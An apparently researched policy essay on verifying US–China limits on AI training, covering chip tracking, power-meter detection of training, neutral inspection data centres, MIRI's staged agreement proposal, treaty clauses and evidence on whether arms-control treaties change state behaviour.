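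Sales records help inspectors check whether a country has declared all its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which is limited to sites big and visible enough to confirm from public sources, accounts for only 15% of the chips.

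New chips are easier to follow than old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. They don't discuss the politics, but China would have to open its own chip factories to inspectors, and it is building those factories partly to escape American control.

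Chips could also report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach several servers at known locations. This would spare countries some inspections, but MIRI warns that a well-resourced government could fake the location of current chips.

### Recording what the chips do

The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Cloud companies already record who uses their chips and for how long, for billing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), much of this information is available for monitoring. But a government that wanted to cheat could order a company to falsify the records.

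Security features in the chips would give the most detail. A chip could sign a record of the code and data it used, and other features could let outsiders test a model without seeing it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted such testing with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that existing chips could withstand attack by a government that owns them. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of several leading companies, and engineers usually can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China and the United States would also each have to trust records from chips designed in the other country.

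Power meters avoid the need to trust the chip. In most large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Answering customers' questions doesn't produce such a steady rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a way to detect the training rhythm with a meter outside the operator's control.

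In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of meter readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise tested hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to produce an equally good model.

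Detection speed matters. Daley writes that if an agreement reveals a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, it provides information but no warning. A meter that detects a run on its first day would leave weeks or months to respond.

These results partly answer the objection in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations. But Kimpson and colleagues concede that other computing with a similar pattern of power use would also set off the alarm. They used simulated power data, and nobody knows yet how well the method would work in a real data centre.

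Even a low rate of false alarms could be a serious problem. The 87% figure is based on an assumed rate of one false alarm per site every thousand days. At that rate, monitors watching 1,000 data centres would get about one false alarm a day. They would need a quick, routine second check, or the two governments would spend much of their time answering accusations.

A meter on the main power cable shows little beyond how busy the site is. Estimating the amount of computing precisely would take many more sensors, possibly one for every chip. Devices that record the traffic between chips would show more, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

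### Testing the records against the declared work

An operator could fabricate detailed records of training it never did. To check the records, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen stretches of the declared training run on a computer they trust, using the declared code and data. If the records are genuine, the results should approximately match. Researchers have found ways to fake some of these records and don't yet have a complete defence.

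Repeating a sample of the declared work shows whether that work is genuine, but not whether the operator did anything else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, along with the time. If an inspector later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounts for all that traffic. The method doesn't cover data centres that inspectors don't know of.

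Baker and colleagues would also compare the total computing that the sensors measured with the amount that the declared work needed. The two should match, much as the chemicals Syria made should have equalled what it used plus what it handed over. The check is only as accurate as the sensors. If they measured use to within 5%, the operator of a 100,000-chip data centre could hide work equal to 5,000 chips running all the time.

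The trusted computer has to handle some of the most valuable secrets in either country. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest a neutral data centre that both governments would build, inspect and guard. The centre would take in the secret code and data and release only a verdict on compliance. Before any test, the operator would hand over a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The operator could not then substitute a file that looked more compliant.

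If this worked, it would remove much of the transparency–security trade-off. Because no inspector would need to see the secrets, it would also address the suspicion that international inspectors would spy for one side, as UNSCOM apparently did in Iraq. Lawfare makes a similar case for testing private data without revealing it.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They think engineers might design and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Their forecast is more credible because it assumes difficult conditions, including training spread over many small sites and secret military use of the same technology. However, it depends on a neutral data centre that nobody has yet built.

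The serious effort also seems barely to have started. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main hardware approaches, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for such hardware in 2025. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes what engineers have built so far. Amodo is developing a system that repeats declared work on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, has set up test racks for a government-funded team to attack, and the team publishes the failures as well as the successes. Amodo has an interest in promoting such work, but it also reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

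Some Chinese scholars are interested too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without exposing a model or its data. Dong is more optimistic than Baker and colleagues, who worry more about the chips that would have to run the mathematics than about the mathematics itself.

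### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement would fail first through hidden data centres. Below 10,000 chips, a site's cooling and electricity use begin to look like those of an ordinary business. They expect a site of 100,000 chips to be hard to conceal, but can't rule one out. They estimate that monitors would be unable to trace about a million existing chips to any owner.

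How much a hidden site matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Published proposals would forbid training runs that use more than a set number of operations, ranging from 10^24 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) to 10^27. The table shows roughly how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach three possible limits if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed.

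| Chips at the hidden site | Limit of 10^24 | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A low limit covers more of the dangerous models, but monitors are much less likely to catch a violation. A site of 1,000 chips could break the lowest limit in a month, while monitors enforcing the highest could mostly ignore sites too small for satellites to find.

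People may reveal a site that satellites miss, and many people work on a leading model. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues suggest keeping interview questions narrow to protect other secrets. However, the Soviet germ-weapons programme was huge and still stayed largely hidden until a defector described it. A government could also use a small team and watch it closely, and AI is taking over some of the engineering, which will make such teams smaller.

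National intelligence agencies can search for sites without the other country's help, but they may not want to reveal how they found one. This is one reason no government has ever requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons.

If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for those sold before the agreement. The longer governments wait to start a register, the more untracked chips there will be.

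### What a limit on training would miss

A fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose, for illustration, that developers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.3 × 10^24 after three years, and a hidden site of 10,000 chips could train it in under four days instead of 29. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller sites. Baker and colleagues conclude that no such limit could work forever. They see monitoring of the most advanced models as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

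Developers can also make a model more capable after the large training run. Some models, for example, solve harder problems when they do more computing before they answer. Daley therefore treats training as a useful warning sign but not as a measure of what a country's AI can do.

Military data centres would be another gap. If the agreement exempted them, a government could move a forbidden training run to one. If it didn't, inspectors might learn about intelligence work or war plans. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centres away from other secret equipment, so that later inspections would expose less. They also suggest research on data centres in movable containers, which inspectors could check before the armed forces took them to secret locations.

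Inspectors would find a rule about what military AI may do even harder to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can confirm. For example, they could use neutron readings to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Researchers have no comparable measurement that shows whether an AI system will behave dangerously.

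### How secrecy and doubt reinforce each other

Daley's main worry is that better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose China offers only monthly totals of chip use, because daily records would show when its laboratories run their experiments. American analysts can't rule out a hidden training run from monthly totals, so they ask for more. Their AI software can also combine the totals with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and future software may extract even more from stored records. China knows this, so it wants to share less.

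Officials who dislike the agreement can then present the remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it. To satisfy them, the American government has to demand more access, which makes China more afraid of spying.

Daley suggests designing each check to reveal only whether the inspected country is complying. That country should be able to see what a monitoring device collected, kept and passed on. Experts from both sides should also agree in advance how to test the devices, and publish the devices' error rates. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not stop it.

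Governments have broken similar cycles before. The United States dropped its demand to inspect Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere" and settled for visits to declared sites and permanent monitoring, including a sensor, at one missile factory. In 1988 the two countries exchanged data from past nuclear tests, which reduced American doubts and gave away little. Power meters could work the same way, because inspectors could use them to answer one question without seeing the model. But in both cases the leaders wanted an agreement, and Daley is right that no technology can make leaders want one.

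### The cryptography and hacking findings of December 2026

Many of these checks depend on secure cryptography. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. They said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings, and have also said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

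Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect AI verification. It would depend on which kind of cryptography they concern:

- If someone could make two different files with the same fingerprint, an operator could commit to one and later show inspectors the other.
- If someone could forge digital signatures, a chip's record of its own work would be worthless.
- If someone could break the encryption, a rival could read the secrets in any records it had copied.

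Engineers could replace a weak method for future records, but they couldn't take back secrets a rival had already copied. This gives governments another reason to keep detailed records only briefly.

AI models have also become much better at breaking into computers. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is weak evidence that models could break into a neutral data centre that two governments guard and keep off the internet, but it does make connecting monitoring devices to ordinary company networks riskier. The same models could also help both sides find flaws in the devices before installing them.

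Counting chips and metering power depend less on cryptography, although cameras and meters often use it to protect their readings. Governments that combined several of Baker and colleagues' verification layers would be less vulnerable to a single mathematical discovery that broke the cryptography.

### Which AI rules others could check

On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses three complementary kinds of checks, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic records under proof, and monitoring hardware under infrastructure. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Governments could begin most oversight now, while the strongest proofs and hardware need investment first.

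The table sorts possible rules on this basis. "Now" means that the methods exist, not that either government would accept them.

| Possible rule | When others could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declare all data centres above about 10 megawatts | Now | A country may deliberately hide one |
| Keep to an agreed number of chips at declared sites | Now, with inspectors | The count doesn't show what the chips do |
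| Switch off an agreed group of chips | Now, with inspectors | The owner loses their use |
| Put money or chips into a joint research centre | Now | Members can still do other work at home |
| Record all new AI chips from the factory onwards | After investment | Both countries' factories must take part |
| Declare large training runs at known data centres | After investment | Small violations fall within the margin of error |
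| Run only models that have passed agreed safety tests | After investment | The tests may miss dangerous abilities |
| Do no forbidden training at small, hidden sites | No known reliable check | They look like ordinary buildings |
| Stop research on more efficient algorithms | No known reliable check | The work leaves few physical traces |
| Keep humans in control of weapons | No known acceptable check | Inspectors would learn how to defeat the weapons |

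The rule on safety tests needs better tests as well as better monitoring. Inspectors might one day be able to prove which model a company is running, but MIRI notes that new models' capabilities are growing faster than researchers' ability to test them.

Daley's agreement depends on two rules in the table, one on known data centres and one on hidden sites. Even after years of investment, the agreement would be only partly verifiable, and its value as a warning would depend on how large a hidden training run each government could tolerate.

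Harack and colleagues expect checks on AI weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious work. Yet the American and Chinese presidents' promises so far are about human control of nuclear weapons and military operations. The two presidents have not agreed to declare any data centres, although inspectors could start checking those now.

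## Proposals for AI agreements that start with weak checks

Reliable checks on AI training may be years away, but the United States and China could begin with promises that need little checking and add limits as monitoring improves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sketch one way to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the two countries to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until someone can build it safely. They accept that neither government is willing to do so yet, so an appendix describes six stages leading to the halt.

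### The six stages

The appendix sets no dates or test for moving from one stage to the next, so the last column of the table lists what each stage would need, inferred from that stage's contents.

| Stage | What each side discloses | What each side stops | What has to work first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited data on chips and AI research | Some uses of AI; first use of AI cyberattacks on power, finance, health and elections | Nothing technical |
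| 2 | Yearly confidential reports on its most consequential AI systems and its data centres; notice of large training runs | Nothing more | Enough chip tracking to test the reports |
| 3 | Whatever trials of chip monitoring require | Nothing fixed; the two sides negotiate limits | Prototype monitoring devices |
| 4 | A register of chip clusters; code and data for medium-sized training runs | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Monitoring that both sides trust |

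In the fifth stage, governments use the halt to work on safety and on problems such as unemployment. In the sixth, they let superintelligence go ahead.

The Lima statement and the 2026 dialogue cover part of the plan's first stage, and the new incident channel resembles one in its second stage. Neither government has promised to give the other any data on its chips.

The plan becomes much more demanding at the fourth stage. Until then, the two countries mostly share information. The full agreement would then ban any training run above 10^24 operations, which is less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model it released in December 2024. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. The appendix has no intermediate stage in which the two countries try out a looser limit.

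The institute's staff have taken different positions on whether to recommend stages. Scher and colleagues call their staged plan "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' earlier *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against smaller first steps on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. But a later post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team recommends a similar phased rollout.

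### How the thresholds fit together

Under the full agreement, developers could freely do training runs below 10^22 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to submit their code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a registered, monitored building. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover few individuals.

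Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This is roughly two and a half times the speed assumed in the last section, because they expect cheaters to use less precise arithmetic and run their chips efficiently. The largest unregistered cluster would then reach the training limit in

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years.

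Someone who stays below the registration threshold therefore can't easily break the main limit with one cluster. The other limits are easier to break. The same 16 chips would reach 10^22 operations in about a week, so their owner could easily skip the approval process for medium-sized runs. In about 73 days, the owner could also exceed the limit on further training of an existing model. Ten such clusters working together could reach the main limit in the same time, if splitting the work didn't slow them down. The draft forbids linking small clusters in this way, but monitors would have to find the clusters to enforce this.

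Scher and colleagues also stage the registration of chips, starting with the largest clusters.

| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When monitors should have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For most cluster sizes, monitors would arrive shortly before a cluster could finish a forbidden run started on the first day. But the draft treaty gives countries only 120 days to register everything, while this timetable allows up to two years for the smallest clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that a staged start gives governments more opportunity to hide chips. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

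### The case for starting early

Early stages would give engineers time to test equipment before anyone's security depends on it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to report their own use securely are two to five years away. They think engineers could add such features to existing chips in one to two years, but only if governments already know where the chips are. Registering chips in the first stage could therefore save time in the fourth, even if the register seems almost useless at first.

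In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that some early steps are worth taking even if governments never decide to halt AI. He recommends tracking chips, paying for research on monitoring, keeping chipmaking in few countries and exchanging information on where large data centres are. These steps would cost relatively little now and would let governments restrain AI later if they wanted to. Most of them don't depend on a rival's honesty. For example, the United States can track its own chips whatever China does.

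Delay could do much more harm. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. If a model turned out to be dangerous, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

An exchange of data-centre locations would also do little harm if one side lied. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so an honest country would reveal little that its rival couldn't discover, and it would give up no chips or research. A false list might help the other side later, as Syria's declaration helped inspectors. The honest side would lose mainly if it trusted the list so much that it stopped looking for hidden sites.

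Officials who run an exchange like this also learn whom to call and what the other side means by its terms. This matters for AI because the two governments have not yet said what counts as an incident.

### Three ways that staging could fail

A weak first stage could last for decades, as it did with nuclear test bans, or never lead to a stronger one, as with the biological weapons ban so far. Leaders who have announced an AI agreement may feel less pressure to negotiate a stricter one. Some supporters of the US–China dialogue don't want it to lead to a stricter agreement. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiated commitments and no discussion of export controls.

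One reason to leave export controls out of these proposals is that the leading country could give up its bargaining power too early. According to Fluegel, the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. Fluegel argues that the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for Chinese safety commitments, because China could abandon its commitments at any time and the United States couldn't get the chips back.

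This is a good argument against selling chips in the first stage. It is a weaker argument against exchanging information, since both sides give up something similar. The United States could also offer China access to chips in American data centres. It could cut off that access within a day, though China would keep any models it had trained by then. But if the United States never agrees to negotiate over export controls, it will have little to offer China in return for accepting inspectors.

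The most serious problem is that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls quickly, by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year according to estimates Barnett cites. If the two governments spent five years on the early stages while they waited for secure chips, work that takes 10^24 operations today would then take about 4 × 10^21, even at the slowest of these rates. The 16 unregistered chips could do it in three days instead of two years, and the run would be too small to need anyone's approval. At the fastest rate, one year of progress would cut the time on the same chips to 12 days.

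Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, so governments would not necessarily be in danger at that point. But nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

The full agreement is supposed to stop this erosion by banning research on better algorithms. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) concedes that verifying this ban looks hard and is one of the plan's weak points. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and the small number of people with the necessary skills (thousands or tens of thousands, by its estimate). Even the final agreement would therefore depend partly on a promise that others could check only weakly.

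Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often substitute for monitoring devices that don't exist yet. Using inspectors would shorten the early stages of an agreement, but each country would have to accept more intrusion sooner, when it trusted the other least.

### Clauses that strengthen an agreement or end it

Treaty drafters have tried several ways to stop a weak agreement from drifting.

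| Clause | Where governments have tried it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limit only what others can check | 1963 test ban, SALT I | Both limits largely held, but weapons development continued outside them |
| Fixed review dates | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Biological Weapons Convention | Neither treaty has gained an amendment; reviews of the second added voluntary reports |
| Automatic expiry | SALT I, START, New START | SALT I's successor never took effect, START's came 14 months late, and New START has none |
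| Agreed triggers | 1936 naval treaty, 2015 Iran nuclear deal | Navies raised the battleship limit in 1938; UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 |
| Right to leave | Most arms treaties | The United States left one treaty in 2002 while Russia was complying, and another in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |

The first clause would suit AI well, and it suggests the looser limit that the six-stage plan lacks. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need just over three years to reach 10^27 operations. If monitors could reliably find only sites larger than that, they could still enforce a limit of 10^27. Once they could find sites of 1,000 chips, the two governments could lower the limit to 10^26, and a hidden site of that size would still need just over three years to reach it. But a limit this high might allow dangerous models.

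A clause setting review dates is the easiest to accept because it only obliges governments to meet. The 2025 draft calls for a review every three years. In that time, the computing power needed for a given AI ability would fall 27-fold even at the slowest estimated rate, so the draft also lets the head of its technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it.

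That default favours the weaker rule, whereas the Iran deal's default favoured the stricter one. Any of the major powers in the deal could report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant that no permanent member could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025, and sanctions returned the next month, though Russia and China disputed their return. The clause did not get inspectors back into Iran's bombed sites. An AI agreement could use the same kind of default by keeping an emergency limit in force until both governments voted to loosen it.

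A trigger is also useless if the accused country can block it. Under the 2025 draft, the executive council has to approve challenge inspections by consensus. The United States and China would be its first members, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. In the earlier draft, a majority of a 15-member council would have been enough. The change may make the agreement more acceptable to both governments, but it lets each block the inspections the other would most want.

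An expiry date puts pressure only on governments that want to keep the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. START had a 15-year term, with an option to extend it by five years. The 2025 draft has no end date because it is meant to last until superintelligence is safe. An expiry date would make more sense for the early stages. If the first stage ended after two years unless both sides had begun exchanging data-centre lists, leaders would have to start the exchange or publicly let the stage lapse. Even if they let it lapse, other governments would know that the plan had stalled.

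The withdrawal clause is the hardest to get right. START required six months' notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. The 2025 draft requires 12 months, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues want to make leaving very difficult because one country's exit could restart the race. But a country that caught its rival cheating would have no quick way to resume its own work. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats after a year of compliance catches up in 8.6 months, before the notice period would end. Instead of a quick exit, the draft relies on sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, which could start a war if the target were a nuclear power.

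A narrower right would suit the early stages better. If one country refused access or stopped sending data, the other could suspend the matching obligation within days and restore it when the first country complied. The United States did something similar in 2023 when it withheld its New START data.

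## Whether agreements change behaviour or record what states would do anyway

Clauses on review, expiry and withdrawal matter only if the agreement changes what governments do. Counting how many members kept their promises doesn't show whether it does, because a government can easily keep a promise to do what it had already planned.

### Why high compliance proves little

In the early 1990s the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly obey treaties, even when nobody threatens to punish them. They thought states usually fall short because the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to comply, or circumstances have changed. They recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. They distrusted sanctions, which work mainly against weak countries and can set off rounds of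 retaliation.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that compliance is high because most treaties require little of states. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. Treaties have the same selection problem, because governments choose what to attempt and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

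Suppose, for illustration, that 100 countries consider a treaty banning a weapon. Eighty of them don't want it, and all 80 sign. Of the 20 that do want it, five sign. The treaty persuades three of those five to give the weapon up, and the other two cheat. Then 83 of the 85 members comply, or 98%, while all 15 countries outside the treaty build the weapon. The treaty looks like a triumph, but it changed what three countries did. (Three fewer countries with a dangerous weapon might still be well worth a treaty.)

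Scholars have argued about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty changes what states do or records what they would do anyway. Pessimists, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, think states join because they have little intention of building a bomb, so the treaty selects such states more than it restrains them. Statistical studies haven't settled the question, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that their results vary.

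### How far treaties departed from existing plans

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this standard the SALT agreements were shallow. SALT I froze land-based launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40% by 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%.

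They use a model of tariffs to explain why deep agreements are rare. Without a treaty, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff, though both would gain if both charged less. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each country responds to a breach by abandoning the treaty for two periods. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying, so the punishment has to last longer. Even if one breach ended the treaty forever, the deepest cut that would hold is about 37%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose. The model also assumes that each country can see the other's tariff, so a treaty with poor monitoring would have to be even shallower.

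Trade rules have developed roughly as the model predicts. Under GATT, the earlier world trade agreement, either side in a dispute could veto a ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much stricter trade rules in the 1990s, they also gave up the veto and made permission to retaliate almost automatic.

The 1987 ban on medium-range missiles and the START treaty of 1991 are harder to explain this way. Both were deep, and neither included penalties. The missile ban eliminated 846 American missiles and about 1,750 Soviet ones. Downs and colleagues hesitate to call these treaties exceptions, because the Soviet government that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, credits the missile ban at least as much to Gorbachev's arrival as to the American missiles deployed to force it. Both treaties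 also had inspectors, so they don't show that a deep agreement can survive with weak verification.

The treaty on missile defence shows how a limit that barely constrains a state at first can constrain it later. In 1969 the Pentagon wanted 12 sites, but the first phase of the system passed the Senate only on a tie-breaking vote. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy then began to favour a strict limit, because it would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress was willing to fund at home. At that point the treaty would have required the United States to give up almost nothing. By 1971 they believed Congress would pay for four sites, and they pressed for a deal giving the United States four and the Soviet Union one. Moscow held out for equal numbers, and the final limit was two each.

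So a limit that had matched American plans in 1969 blocked what the Pentagon wanted two years later. The limit may not have mattered much, because the United States soon closed the only site it built, judging it a waste of money. Still, a government's plans can change after it signs, and an agreement that was easy to accept may become harder to keep.

### What studies of many treaties found

The broadest test of whether treaties work is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada and colleagues. Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* how the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. The team then combined the results of the 82 better studies.

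Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman report no such association for complaint procedures, oversight or transparency in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

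That is awkward both for people who want better monitoring and for those who would do without it. The most likely explanation is that information about a breach changes little if nobody acts on it, as victims in Syria found. This also fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which detection deters cheating only because punishment follows.

Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties without enforcement, outside trade and finance, are probably not worth the effort. Their evidence doesn't establish this for arms control between two rivals. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which leaves out SALT, START and anything the United States and China might sign alone. Some fields also had too few good studies to detect an effect if there was one. Governments may also put sanctions only into treaties they already mean to keep, in which case adding sanctions to another treaty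 wouldn't necessarily make it work.

Two statistical studies deal with arms control directly. Koubi (1994), in *Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements*, used data from 1816 to 1992 and found that states tend to agree on limits when their military build-ups are already slowing. After an agreement, military spending stayed lower only in the short run. The thesis *Arms control agreements* found that spending fell before such treaties and that the restraint afterwards lasted about three years. The two studies are too alike to count as independent confirmation, but both suggest that agreements partly record a change that was already under way.

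Koubi also found significantly less international conflict after agreements. Arms control could have caused this, but states could equally have signed when they were getting on better and would have fought less anyway.

### When rivals accept light monitoring

States also choose how closely to monitor an agreement. For her doctoral dissertation, *Enemies in Agreement* (2014), Vaynman assembled a dataset of all agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007, including what information each agreement required them to share. After controlling for other causes, she found that agreements were more likely when one side's domestic politics were volatile, such as after a change of leader or during public unrest. A new leader may bring a new foreign policy, which gives a rival a reason to reconsider its own.

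Vaynman (2026) develops the argument in a book of the same name. When rivals that have been getting along through informal understandings become less sure that these will last, they hedge by writing them into an agreement with light monitoring. Rivals that expect to be deceived would normally sign nothing, but uncertainty may persuade them to take a chance on an agreement with intensive checks. The 1987 missile ban is an example of this second case, since Gorbachev's rise made American officials less certain that the Soviet Union would stay hostile.

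If Vaynman is right, the states that sign lightly monitored agreements are mostly those that were already behaving well, while inspectors are used where both sides expect trouble. Comparing how well states comply with and without inspectors would then make weak agreements look better than they are.

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons fits her hedging path fairly well. Biden and Xi put in writing a restraint that both countries already practised, and they did so eleven days after an election that would change the American president. But China had earlier refused similar wording, and one case can't confirm a theory. On AI training, where each side would expect the other to cheat, her argument points towards either close inspection or no agreement.

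An analysis in War on the Rocks that covered more than the American and Russian treaties found that states have agreed on arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. This suggests that governments don't have to wait for good relations to reach an agreement.

### How a rule could work without inspectors

A norm, or shared expectation about how governments should behave, can restrain a government that no foreigner is watching only if people inside that government act on it. Lawyers may refuse to approve a weapon, legislators may refuse to pay for it, or officers may leave it out of training and plans. If no one inside acts on the norm, the government may respond to it only by hiding the work, as the Soviet Union did with the biological weapons ban.

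The missile-defence treaty is a good example of a norm working through a legislature. In the 1980s the Reagan administration reinterpreted the treaty to permit tests of new anti-missile technology. Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the traditional reading. Many members also disliked the programme for other reasons, but the treaty gave them a legal standard to hold the president to.

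Hoffman thinks treaties that work do so mostly through norms. He cites studies that found larger effects when they measured from the date of signing, much smaller ones from ratification, and none from the date a treaty took legal force. If legal obligation caused the effects, one would expect them to be largest when measured from the date the treaty took force. However, governments may sign as their policies are changing for other reasons. Downs and colleagues note that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. The timing would be the same whether governments were preparing to comply or had written down cuts that companies were making anyway.

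Governments can also sign a treaty instead of changing their behaviour. In Hoffman's review, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results of any treaty, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they would face few consequences. If so, the treaty gave political cover to governments whose behaviour it was meant to change.

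The rules on oil pollution from ships show another way to deal with conduct that nobody can see. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. From 1978 the rules instead required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that they would have less oily water to dump. Port officials could see whether a ship had the tanks and detain it if it did not, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

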